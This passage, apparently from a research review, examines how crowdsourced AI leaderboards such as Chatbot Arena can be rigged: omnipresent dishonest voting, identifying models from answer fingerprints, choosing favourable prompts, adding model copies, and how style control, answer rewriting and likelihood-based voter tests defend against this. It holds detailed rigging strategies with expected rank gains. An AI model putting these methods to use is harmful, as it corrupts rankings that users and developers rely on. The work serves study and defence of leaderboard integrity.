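| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 455 | 98.3% |

Across the 18 models in both sources, the rank correlation between ease of recognition and rating is about 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. DALL·E 3 HD was among the easiest to recognise despite its low rating, so a distinctive look is not always attractive. With so few models, the comparison could miss a moderate relation. The two FLUX models may also have been harder to recognise because the study included three others from the same family.

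A more direct test would be to have voters judge both the original and altered versions of the same pairs of pictures. If the changes made a model harder to identify but it won just as often, at least part of its fingerprint could be removed without reducing its appeal.

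## How votes on other models' battles move a target's rank

Arena fits all the scores jointly, so an attacker can move the target's rank by voting in battles between other models. This takes far fewer interactions than voting only in the target's battles, but many more dishonest votes.

### Three models and six votes

Suppose a leaderboard has three models, A, B and C, and each pair has met in 100 battles. A and B won 50 each against each other, A beat C 60 to 40, and B beat C 65 to 35.

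The Bradley-Terry fit sets the scores so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When every pair has played equally often, the scores therefore rank models by total wins, and B leads A by 115 to 110. If six of B's wins over C had gone to C instead, B's total would fall to 109, and A would take first place with 110.

| Model | Wins before | Score before | Wins after | Score after |
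|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | +24 | 110 | +23 |
| B | 115 | +36 | 109 | +21 |
| C | 75 | −59 | 81 | −45 |

Scores are in points above or below the average of the three models. A took part in none of the six battles and its score hardly changed, but it rose in rank because B fell below it.

A real attacker can't change other people's votes, only add new ones. In the original example, any one of these additions would put A ahead of B:

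- 6 wins for A over B
- 9 wins for C over B
- 15 wins for A over C

A vote for C over B helps A more than a vote for A over C does, because a vote's direct pull on a model's score equals the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. B has a predicted 63% chance of beating C, so a loss pulls B's score down by 0.63. A has a predicted 62% chance of beating C, so another win pulls A's score up by only 0.38. A vote for A over B helps A most because it pulls A's score up and B's score down.

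Fleisig and colleagues connect this weakness to the Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With n candidates, a voter's first choice gets n points, the second n − 1, and so on. Supporters of A can hurt a strong rival, B, by ranking a weak candidate, C, above it. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the Bradley-Terry model implicitly ranks candidates as the Borda count does, so Fleisig and colleagues expected leaderboards to share the Borda count's known weaknesses.

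### Rigging every battle

Min and colleagues designed two forms of omnipresent voting, which differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with the full voting record can calculate how each possible vote would change the scores, and picks the win, tie or abstention that most improves the target's score relative to the model one place above it. Maximizing the target's score alone worked less well.

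An attacker who has only the published scores must use the Elo formula to estimate the effect of each vote. The attacker then picks the vote that most improves the target's predicted win rates against the two models in the battle. If the target is not in the battle, this is generally a vote against the model whose score is closer to the target's, because a small change in score affects the predicted result most when two models are nearly equal.

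Min and colleagues simulated both versions on about 1.7 million real Arena votes covering 129 models. They kept 90% of the votes as the existing record and added rigged votes to it. At first they assumed that the attacker knew every model's name, that the site drew models evenly and that nobody else was voting. The table shows the average gain for six targets, whose average starting rank was 92nd. The results for target-only voting are ranges because they depend on what the attacker did when the target was absent.

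| New battles | Places gained, target-only | Places gained, omnipresent |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0–1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1–3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 2–5 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 4–7 | 14 |
| 50,000 | 12–13 | 21–22 |

After 20,000 battles, omnipresent voting had raised the target about 10 places, compared with an average of about 4 for target-only voting. With 129 models, however, the target appears in only about 310 of those battles. An attacker who voted only in those 310 gained five places, while the omnipresent attacker cast up to 20,000 votes to gain ten. Omnipresent voting needs fewer battles for the same gain, but each rigged vote achieves much less and adds to the record that a site can inspect.

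The gains were much smaller for better-known models. Min and colleagues repeated the test with 22 other targets, most of which ranked higher, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. After 20,000 battles, omnipresent voting had raised them by an average of two places, and target-only voting by about one. GPT-4 Turbo's November 2023 version rose from 12th to 5th with the method based on published scores, but didn't move with the method based on the full record. GPT-4o mini stayed 4th under every strategy, and no target reached first place.

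These results don't support the best-known claim about the attack. In the abstract of the conference version, Min and colleagues write that it can improve rankings with only "hundreds of" new votes, and they repeat this in a summary for general readers. The smallest number of votes in the paper's tables is 5,000. Those votes raised the target five places on average, or about one place per 1,000 votes, so a few hundred might be enough to lift a model past a close rival. But the tables don't show this, much less that a few hundred votes can reorder the top of the leaderboard.

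### When the attacker cannot name every model

Omnipresent voting requires the attacker to recognise both models in a battle, so recognition errors should matter more than in target-only voting. Min and colleagues tested this by hiding the models' identities from the attacker in a share of the battles. The table shows how many places the target gained.

| Battles not identified | Target-only, abstaining otherwise | Omnipresent, full record | Omnipresent, published scores |
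|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 30% | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Omnipresent voting still raised the target four to six places when the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, and target-only attackers who abstained still achieved a small gain. So a defence that prevents recognition half the time would weaken these attacks but not stop them.

Another test removed the target from the new battles. Omnipresent voting still raised it by five or six places, while target-only voting left it where it was or lowered it. This is the clearest evidence that the indirect effect in the three-model example also occurs in a real voting record. Adding 100,000 votes from other people lowered the attacker's gain by only about one place on average, though that is a small number compared with the 1.5 million votes already in the record.

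Min and colleagues then built a more realistic test with an actual classifier, using 25 models, mostly small open ones, and about 23,000 English votes between them. They trained RoBERTa, a text model from 2019, on answers to 4,000 prompts per model, which took a few hours on two graphics processors. On new prompts, its first guess was right about 79% of the time, against 4% by chance, and its first five guesses included the right model 97% of the time. If errors on the two answers are independent, the classifier would name both models correctly in about 62% of battles.

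The researchers also collected answers from Arena's own site, where they could choose three of the models by name. The classifier correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30 answers, and 328 of 360 overall. This is evidence that a detector trained on privately collected answers can work on the site's answers, but it covers only three models.

The table shows how far each target rose in this test. The omnipresent results are for prompts from HC3, a question-and-answer dataset. A second set of prompts gave similar results.

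| Target | Target-only, perfect recognition | Omnipresent, full record | Omnipresent, published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Omnipresent voting raised targets by an average of about five places with the full record and three with published scores, compared with two for target-only voting. In the paper's description of this test, the attacker sees only the published scores, so three places is the fairer estimate. Omnipresent voting also raised the targets with unfamiliar prompts and on a length-controlled version of the leaderboard. It still beat target-only voting when the researchers added five models that the classifier wasn't trained to recognize.

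Still, this small leaderboard is easier to attack than Arena. Each of its models appears in 8% of battles, compared with less than 1% on Arena, and the classifier has to distinguish 25 models instead of about 300. But an attacker doesn't have to recognise every model. Cho and Kim showed this with an attacker who rigged only battles involving the target or a model ranked just above it.

### A simpler rule on a smaller board

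Fleisig and colleagues tested omnipresent voting on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They first used a method like that of Min and colleagues, which recalculates the scores for each possible winner. They noticed that the best choice was usually the opposite of the honest vote, and turned this into a simple rule in which the voter picks the target if it is in the battle and the worse answer if it is not.

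The simple rule needs no recalculation, and the attacker has to recognise only the target. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 rigged votes and recorded the highest rank each model reached.

| | Recalculating scores | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise | 20 places | 15 places |
| Models that rose more than ten places | 23 | 21 |
| Models that moved into the top five | 8 | 15 |

The simple rule did better near the top, even though the other method picks the most helpful vote at every step. This is probably because voting for worse answers lowers strong models' ratings and raises weak ones'. Strong models are the main obstacles for a target that already ranks fairly high, and weak models are too far behind to overtake it.

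Models just below a tight cluster were the easiest to move. The number of rivals within 50 points above a model best predicted how far it could rise. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had more votes.

To recognize an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Fleisig and colleagues calculated how likely the model would have been to write each token of an answer, then averaged the results over the whole answer. The first 30 tokens were enough to recognize many models. A closed model doesn't provide these probabilities, so the researchers asked it the same question once and measured how closely its answer matched the one under test, character by character.

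The tests covered seven open-weight models and three GPT models. Each test used 200 answers, 25% of them from the target. When the method picked out the answers most likely to be the target's, it was right more than 80% of the time for all but one of the open-weight models. For the GPT models, it was right only 40–50% of the time.

These figures would be much lower on the live site, where the target writes about one answer in 300 rather than one in four as in the test. A precision of 80% in the test means that the odds that the target wrote an answer are 12 times higher for a picked answer than for a random one. On the live site, the same increase would give a picked answer only about a 4% chance of being the target's. For a GPT model, the chance would be below 1%.

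Fleisig and colleagues think recognition is good enough for the simple rule, although their main simulations assume it is perfect. Mistakes do less harm here than in target-only voting, because most votes under the rule go against the better answer in battles without the target.

The rank gains were measured on a data set of about 100,000 votes, far smaller than Arena's text leaderboard, and the 10,000 rigged votes were about 10% of it. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the data set from a quarter to twice its original size, the number of rigged votes needed for a given rise grew roughly in proportion. A rise of two or three places took up to 2% of the votes, which would be about 185,000 on the text leaderboard of November 2026. Ten percent would be more than 900,000. These are rough extrapolations, since the tests with more than 100,000 votes reused existing battles. Fewer rigged votes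 would be needed on Arena's smaller leaderboards, and the researchers say the ones for code and search are close in size to their data set.

### Favourable prompts and extra models

An attacker can raise a model without recognising any answers by choosing prompts that suit it. Fleisig and colleagues looked for the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of real battles in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places, almost as far as with dishonest votes. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 added battles moved some models. Choosing prompts by type, such as maths or creative writing, raised models by up to 14 places.

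The largest gains may be partly luck. A language could qualify with as few as 20 battles, and a model can win most of 20 battles by chance. Copying those battles thousands of times assumes the model would keep winning at the same rate. This is a serious concern because, in the researchers' own analysis, models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles. The gains from broad prompt types are more convincing, since they probably rest on more data.

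Developers, unlike ordinary voters, can also add models to the leaderboard. In the three-model example, suppose A's developer adds a model, D, which loses to A 65 to 35 but to B only 55 to 45. A's total rises to 175 wins and B's to 170, so A takes the lead even though every vote is honest.

Fleisig and colleagues tested this by adding up to ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most. Most targets rose one to seven places, and one rose 15. Combining the added copies with favourable prompts raised one model 45 places. However, ten copies are a large addition to a field of 55, and a site can refuse to list many near-identical models.

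The researchers also proposed giving more weight in the scoring to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The idea comes from Nauru's election method, which gives 1 point for a first choice, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections. Political scientists have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations in both countries, but found them much less effective in Nauru.

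### How few votes decide first place

A ranking can depend on a handful of votes even when nobody is cheating. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied a set of 57,477 Arena votes and found that removing just two of them changed the top-ranked model. (This is a different group from the Huang, Nasr and colleagues who built the detectors for 22 models.)

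The two leading models, both versions of GPT-4, were almost tied. Both deleted votes were defeats of GPT-4-1106-preview by much weaker models, Vicuna 13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous 7B (45th). Without those defeats, GPT-4-1106-preview moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. It had taken part in more battles than any other model in the data, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain the change.

To find such votes, the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the scores. The refit confirms that the order changes, but an even smaller set of votes might also change it.

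*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended this method to compare removing, reversing and adding votes. Each search stopped when the changes reached 5% of the data. The table shows how many changes each study needed to replace the top-ranked model, team or player.

| Data | Votes or games (rounded) | Removed (Huang, Shen) | Removed (Oyarhoseini) | Reversed | Added |
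|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,500 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,500 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-bench | 3,400 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 109,900 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55–77 |

The two studies' estimates of how many votes must be removed sometimes differ widely, so "none found" doesn't prove that no set of added votes would work. The basketball result shows that this sensitivity also occurs outside AI leaderboards, and it can arise wherever the two leaders are close.

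MT-bench was the most stable of the AI data sets. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also has only six models, and a small group is less likely to contain two that are nearly equal.

The rankings look less fragile when uncertainty intervals are taken into account. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also asked how many changes to the votes would put the lower of two neighbouring models far enough ahead that the intervals for their scores didn't overlap. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes as simply reversing their order. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, reversing the order took the removal of two votes, while meeting the stricter test took 19. Many of the rank changes that a few votes can cause are therefore between models that the data can't separate anyway.

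### Why removing votes is not the same as rigging them

The search that found the two deleted votes had access to every model's name and every battle's result, and it found the most damaging pair out of about 1.65 billion. An attacker gets whichever models the site draws, has to guess their names, and can't delete anyone else's vote, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could take first place with only two votes.

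Adding a vote also tends to have a smaller effect than deleting an upset. Suppose a leading model has a 90% chance of beating a weak one but loses. By the calculation used for the three-model example, that loss pulls its score down by 0.9, and deleting the vote removes that pull. A new win over the same opponent adds only 0.1, so it would take about nine such wins to make up for the loss. Reversing the original vote both removes the 0.9 pull and adds 0.1, for a total change of 1.0, which helps explain why reversals usually needed the fewest changes.

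The attacker can do better by voting for a weak model against the target's rival, since that upset pulls the rival down by about 0.9, so omnipresent voting can be efficient even when the target is absent. But the attacker has to wait for such battles to come up, and the votes look odd because most people would have preferred the rival's answer.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested their method as an attack to move a model up or down across one boundary in the ranking. The attacker voted on a stream of battles they couldn't choose, but knew all the models' names. The method took about 74 votes on average over seven data sets, compared with 92 for the method of Min and colleagues. Most of the data sets had far fewer votes than Arena's text board, so the result shows that fewer than a hundred rigged votes can shift a model by one place on a small board, but gives no estimate for a large one.

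Sensitivity to removed votes matters more for the site's own decisions. Arena's limit on repeated prompts discards about 10% of all votes, thousands of times the share that decided first place in the 57,477-vote set. A reasonable change to the cleaning rules could therefore change the leader when two models are nearly tied. Removing a whole model from the data could do the same. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted all the battles of the most influential model in that set, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

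### Careless votes and hostile votes

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, making 10% of the votes random moved one of three models up five places and another down five. When 10% were hostile instead, all three rose.

Random votes don't favour any model. If 10% of votes are random, a model that would have won 60% of its battles wins about 59%, and one that would have won 40% wins about 41%. The gaps shrink, but with enough votes the order should stay nearly the same. The five-place moves were therefore probably due to chance among closely ranked models. The three models that moved had together appeared in less than 10% of the battles. A leaderboard with more votes would average out most of this noise, but not the effect of hostile votes, because they all push in the same direction.

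Careless votes are also hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, and they rated each answer on separate qualities such as reasoning and writing style.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, and it was low even when one model was much stronger than the other. On questions like these, a vote that differs from other people's is therefore weak evidence of carelessness or cheating, and an attacker could use such questions to disguise rigged votes as differences in taste.

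## Rewriting answers to remove the fingerprint

If style normalisation made all the answers look alike, attackers would find it harder to recognise a model. Style control can't hide which model wrote an answer, because it adjusts only the scores.

### How style control corrects the scores

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how style control adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry fit, namely their length in tokens and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The prediction becomes

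P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is a model's strength, and one unit of β equals about 174 points on Arena's scale. Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that feature sways voters. The fit estimates all the βs and γs together from the votes.

For length, z is based on (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. The researchers then rescale the features to make the γs comparable.

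The original version of LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports a coefficient γ of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling divides each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, then when two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time. That advantage is worth 43 rating points, about six times first place's lead in November 2026. The same difference in headings is worth four points.

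GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had been tied for sixth place. With the correction, GPT-4o mini fell to 11th and Grok-2 mini to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Style control can also remove too much. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate, and the votes don't show whether the length or the accuracy persuaded the voter. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they want to run randomised trials.

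### Tone and other corrections

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added sentiment control. They counted the emojis in each answer and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. When they included these features in the fit, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. These win rates don't separate the effect of tone from the model's quality. In the full fit, positive tones kept a small advantage and the number of emojis made almost no difference.

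In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it made the plain Bradley-Terry fit the default for the search leaderboard while it studied the difference. In May 2026 it added a correction for an advantage held by the answer on the left, along with the same-organisation correction for battles that begin in the middle of direct chats.

Other sites use the same approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that corrects for length, Markdown formatting (the marks that produce headings, lists and bold type) and loading time.

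### Rigging a length-controlled leaderboard

Min and colleagues repeated their 25-model attack on a leaderboard that corrects for length. The table gives the number of places each target gained from omnipresent voting, averaged over two voting methods and two sets of prompts.

| Target | Ordinary leaderboard | Length-controlled leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 2.3 |
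| Qwen1.5 14B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| Average | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The average gain was still about four places, but mostly because of Vicuna. Length control slightly weakened the attack for Llama and Mistral, and made no difference for Qwen. Four small models are too few to show whether length control generally helps or hurts an attacker, but it clearly didn't stop the attack.

There is little reason to expect the fit to remove the effect of rigged votes. It could attribute a rigged win to length only by raising the γ for length. That γ is estimated from all the votes, so a few hundred rigged ones barely change it, and nearly all of their effect goes to the models' own scores.

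Min and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could exploit the correction by choosing prompts that lead to answers of similar length, which would leave smaller length differences to correct for.

### One answer in three steps

To see what style normalisation could hide, suppose someone asks how to keep bread from going stale, and a model answers:

> **Keeping bread fresh**
>
> Certainly! Here are three simple ways to keep bread fresh:
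>
> 1. **Freeze it.** Slice the loaf first, so you can take out only what you need.
> 2. **Use a paper bag.** Plastic traps moisture, which softens the crust.
> 3. **Avoid the fridge.** Cold air makes bread go stale faster.
>
> Overall, freezing is best for bread you won't eat within two days. 🍞

The heading, the bold key points, "Certainly" and "Overall" are all habits that Sun and colleagues found in ChatGPT. The site first removes the Markdown:

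> Keeping bread fresh. Certainly! Here are three simple ways to keep bread fresh: Freeze it. Slice the loaf first, so you can take out only what you need. Use a paper bag. Plastic traps moisture, which softens the crust. Avoid the fridge. Cold air makes bread go stale faster. Overall, freezing is best for bread you won't eat within two days. 🍞

Every word is still there, and so is the emoji, which isn't Markdown. The short commands, each followed by a reason, also show where the list used to be. The site then fixes the length at 25 words:

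> Certainly! Here are three ways to keep bread fresh: freeze it in slices, use a paper bag, and avoid the fridge. Overall, freezing is best.

Length no longer distinguishes this answer from its rival. But the opening and closing words have survived, and they now make up a larger share of the text. Finally, another model paraphrases the whole answer:

> You can stop a loaf drying out by slicing and freezing it, or by keeping it in paper rather than in the refrigerator. Freezing usually works best.

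The rewrite removes the stock phrases but keeps the choice of advice, its order and the recommendation at the end. It also keeps some of the wording, including "slice", "freeze", "paper" and "best". Another model might have suggested a bread box, explained how to revive a stale loaf or asked what kind of bread it was. If a model tends to make the same choices, a detector can learn them.

### How much a paraphrase hides

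Sun and colleagues measured what a detector can still learn from rewritten answers. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each answer, translate it into Chinese, or summarise it in one paragraph. For each kind of rewriting, they trained a new classifier on some of the rewritten answers and tested it on others. The table includes their five chatbots, and four small open models before and after training as assistants.

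| Version of the answers | Five chatbots | Small models, trained as assistants | Small models, before that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 25% |

(The paper elsewhere gives 97.1% for the chatbots' original answers.)

Paraphrasing the chatbots' answers lowered the classifier's score by only about six points. Summarising them lowered it far more, but the classifier still did nearly three times as well as chance, and a one-paragraph summary omits much of what a voter would want to compare.

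Retraining the classifier on rewritten answers makes this a demanding but fair test of normalisation. If Arena rewrote its answers, an attacker could use the model names shown after each vote to label the rewritten text and train a classifier on it, without knowing which model did the rewriting.

Modarres and colleagues also paraphrased the answers in their eight-model test, with and without stripping the surface features. Chance is 12.5%.

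| Version of the answer | Accuracy, all features combined |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 81.4% |
| Beginning and end cut off | 76.1% |
| Formatting removed as well | 71.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and emoji removed as well | 67.0% |
| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| Whole answer paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Whole answer paraphrased, then all of the removals | 55.9% |

Fully paraphrasing answers hid the model no better than cutting off their ends and removing their formatting. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone because a paraphrase changes much of the wording but can keep the layout, which the other method removes.

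In tests by Modarres and colleagues, after the paraphrase and all the removals, a classifier that used only words and short runs of characters identified the model correctly 53.9% of the time, compared with 41.9% for one that used embeddings of the meaning and 23.1% for one that used layout and punctuation. A paraphrase evidently keeps enough of the original vocabulary for a classifier to use. Sun and colleagues concluded from their own tests that an answer's meaning does more to identify the model than its exact words, but these results suggest otherwise.

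An accuracy of 55.9% would still be useful to an attacker, since Min and colleagues found that omnipresent voting worked even when the models in half the battles were unidentified. The comparison is rough because Arena has many more than eight models, and an attacker who misidentifies a model may cast a vote that hurts the target.

### Rewriting towards a common style

In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to disguise fingerprints, which ordinary paraphrasing isn't designed to do. The model rewrote one chatbot's summaries so that classifiers would attribute them to another. Classifiers trained on unaltered summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT correctly identified the source of 85.9% of such summaries. After the rewriting, they attributed 60.8% to the intended wrong model, compared with 33.1% for the best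 of six earlier rewriting methods.

A leaderboard could in principle use the same idea to move every answer towards a single style. But these classifiers were not trained on rewritten text, and an attacker on a live site could train one on it. The result shows that targeted rewriting can mislead an existing detector, but it is weaker evidence that rewriting would defeat a retrained one.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) gives a site reason to doubt that just any AI editor would cover the original style with its own. In August, Shan, Lee and Hao compared human-written texts with texts that AI models had written from scratch, and with 273,420 edited versions that three open models had made from 1,000 human originals.

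AI writing had a more varied vocabulary than human writing and higher entropy, meaning that it spread its use of words more evenly. But editing raised vocabulary variety only slightly and lowered entropy on average, although one of the three editors, GPT-OSS 120B, raised entropy. The largest average effect was a fall in the share of content words, a measure that had contributed little to recognising AI writing.

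The edited texts stayed close to their originals on the study's 14 style measures, which fits the finding that paraphrased answers remain recognisable. But a neural detector separated edited from unedited human texts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the 14 measures. The study used only human writing, so its results apply only indirectly to chatbot answers.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found stronger convergence when AI models rewrote personal narratives. Only 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites were closer in style to their own original than to any of the other 299 originals, but chance would be 0.3%, so some of the writers' style still survived. Matching a rewrite to its original is also harder than recognising a chatbot, because each original was a single text, while an attacker can collect thousands of answers from the same model.

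### What a normalised leaderboard would measure

The main objection to normalisation is that presentation is part of what voters judge. A programmer, for instance, wants code in a block that can be copied. As Li and colleagues write, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". If a site normalised every answer, it would no longer measure which answer people prefer in its original form.

Presentation seems to affect many votes. The blogger ascl1u, in *chatbot arena analysis*, tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles from 11 features such as word count, headings, flattery and hedging, without using the meaning of the answers. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.656, where 0.5 is chance. Some of these features may accompany better content, so the figure doesn't show how many votes presentation decides on its own.

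Rewriting can also change the content. In the bread example, the original recommended freezing bread that would take more than two days to eat. The shortened version dropped that condition, which makes the advice worse for someone who plans to finish the loaf tomorrow. The paraphrase then added "usually", a hedge the model never wrote, and a voter would blame the model for both changes.

Yuan and colleagues warn that a rewriter rewarded only for imitating another model can alter the content, so they also rewarded theirs for factual accuracy. Even a careful rewriter might damage some models' answers more than others', as altering pixels might with images. When models are only a point or two apart, a small difference in damage could change their order.

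A site could answer the first objection by showing original answers in some battles and normalised ones in others, chosen at random, and publishing separate scores for each. People who care about the whole answer could use the original scores, and people who care mainly about its content could use the normalised ones. This would also be the kind of randomised trial that Li and colleagues wanted. The gap between a model's two scores would estimate how much its presentation helps it, provided the rewriter had preserved the content.

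Splitting the votes would make both sets of scores less precise. Models on the text leaderboard have an average of 43,000 votes. For an evenly matched model with that many, halving the votes would widen the margin of error from about 3.3 points to 4.6, ignoring Arena's reweighting and the uncertainty in the opponents' scores. Voters would also have to wait for the rewriter, and Scale AI already treats loading time as a possible source of bias. An attacker could still rig the scores for the original answers, so only people who used the normalised scores would be protected.

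No leaderboard has announced that it normalises answers. LMArena's *arena rank*, which presents the open-source software behind its leaderboards, mentions only style control, as does Arena's current FAQ. The methodology changes Arena has announced up to October 2026 concern which votes to count and how to compute scores.

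## Detecting dishonest voters from their voting record

A site can look for rigging in the votes instead of changing the answers. The usual approach assumes that honest voters broadly agree on which models are better, so someone who votes to move a model's rank should have a voting record that would be unlikely for an honest voter.

Chiang and colleagues measured how often people agree on Arena battles. They had graduate students judge battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students couldn't see the models' names but could check facts with a search engine. Their choices matched the original votes in 73% to 83% of battles, and matched each other's in 79% to 90%. Because honest people disagree this often, a site has to judge a voter on a series of votes.

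### The likelihood test

Huang and colleagues propose a test that compares each voter with simulated honest ones:

1. The site uses past votes to estimate how often honest voters prefer one model to another.
2. It multiplies the probabilities of all the votes a person has cast. The product, L, is the chance that an honest voter would have voted in exactly this way.
3. It converts L into T = −2 ln L, which is higher for less likely records.
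4. It simulates many honest voters, who vote at random with the estimated probabilities, and computes T for each.
5. The p-value is the share of simulated voters whose T is at least as high as the real person's. If it is below 0.01, the site flags the person.

Suppose someone votes in ten battles, and in each, honest voters prefer the stronger model 80% of the time. A vote for the stronger model adds −2 ln 0.8, or 0.45, to T. A vote for the weaker one, an upset, adds 3.22.

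| Upsets in ten votes | T | Honest voters with a T at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 62% |
| 5 | 18.3 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 21.1 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 26.6 | 0.008% |

The test flags a voter only after at least six upsets. Most visitors leave much less evidence. In the Arena data that Huang and colleagues used, visitors cast an average of 3.5 votes each.

The researchers first tried the test on an attacker who always votes for the target and chooses at random in other battles. The test detected this attacker because the random votes produced too many upsets. The number of votes needed for detection depends on how unequal the models are. The table shows roughly how many votes the test needs to catch 90% of people who vote entirely at random, if every battle is equally one-sided.

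| Honest voters who prefer the stronger model | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 30 |
| 60% | 320 |
| 55% | 1,300 |
| 51% | 33,000 |

Arena draws models from the whole leaderboard, so a random voter would get some one-sided battles and the test would need fewer than 33,000 votes. But battles between the top models, where rigging matters most, contribute almost nothing to T. If two models are exactly equal, a vote adds the same amount to T whichever wins.

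### Arena's earlier test

Before this study, Arena already had a related test for detecting malicious users, which Chiang and colleagues described in 2024. It gives each vote a p-value based on earlier votes on the same two models. If 20% of earlier voters made the same unusual choice, the p-value is about 0.2. The test adds up −2 ln p over a person's votes and compares the total with a threshold that rises with the number of votes. It does this at five randomly chosen points in the first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks.

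The researchers tried the test on 25 anomalous users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 anomalous users and one ordinary user. The paper reports a true positive rate of about 90%, but that is the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14). The test found only 52% of the anomalous users. These users also seem to have been careless rather than dishonest, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the test detects rigging.

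*SciArena* (2025), which presents a leaderboard for questions about scientific literature, uses the same procedure and counts only votes from users who pass. Its researchers reviewed a sample of votes from the public and could judge 133 of them. They considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. A voter's record can therefore contain a fair number of strange choices without indicating an attack.

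### Publishing slightly false scores

Huang et al. and Min et al. both found that the likelihood test mostly misses attackers who mix in votes like those of ordinary users. The public leaderboard helps such attackers because it shows which model most people would prefer.

In Huang and colleagues' second design, the site keeps the true scores private and adds random noise to the scores on the public leaderboard. Anyone who uses the published scores to imitate honest voters will then copy the errors too. The site tests each voter by dividing the probability of their voting record under the published scores by its probability under the true ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more attackers at the same rate of false alarms, provided the site has both sets of probabilities right.

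Suppose A really leads B by 100 points, but the published scores put B 100 points ahead. An honest voter votes for B 36% of the time, and someone copying the published scores does so 64% of the time. Each vote for B multiplies the ratio of the record's probability for a copier to its probability for an honest voter by 1.78, and each vote for A divides it by 1.78. After seven votes for B and three for A, the record is ten times as probable for a copier as for an honest voter.

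In the experiments, more noise improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks. Huang and colleagues measured this displacement as the average change in rank. The table gives a rough calculation of how far noise would move models on the text leaderboard of November 2026, where first place led second by seven points. The last column gives the number of votes an average copier would cast before their record became 100 times as probable for a copier as for an honest voter, assuming evenly matched models.

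| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the top two models swap places | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16% | 22,000 |
| 20 points | 40% | 1,400 |
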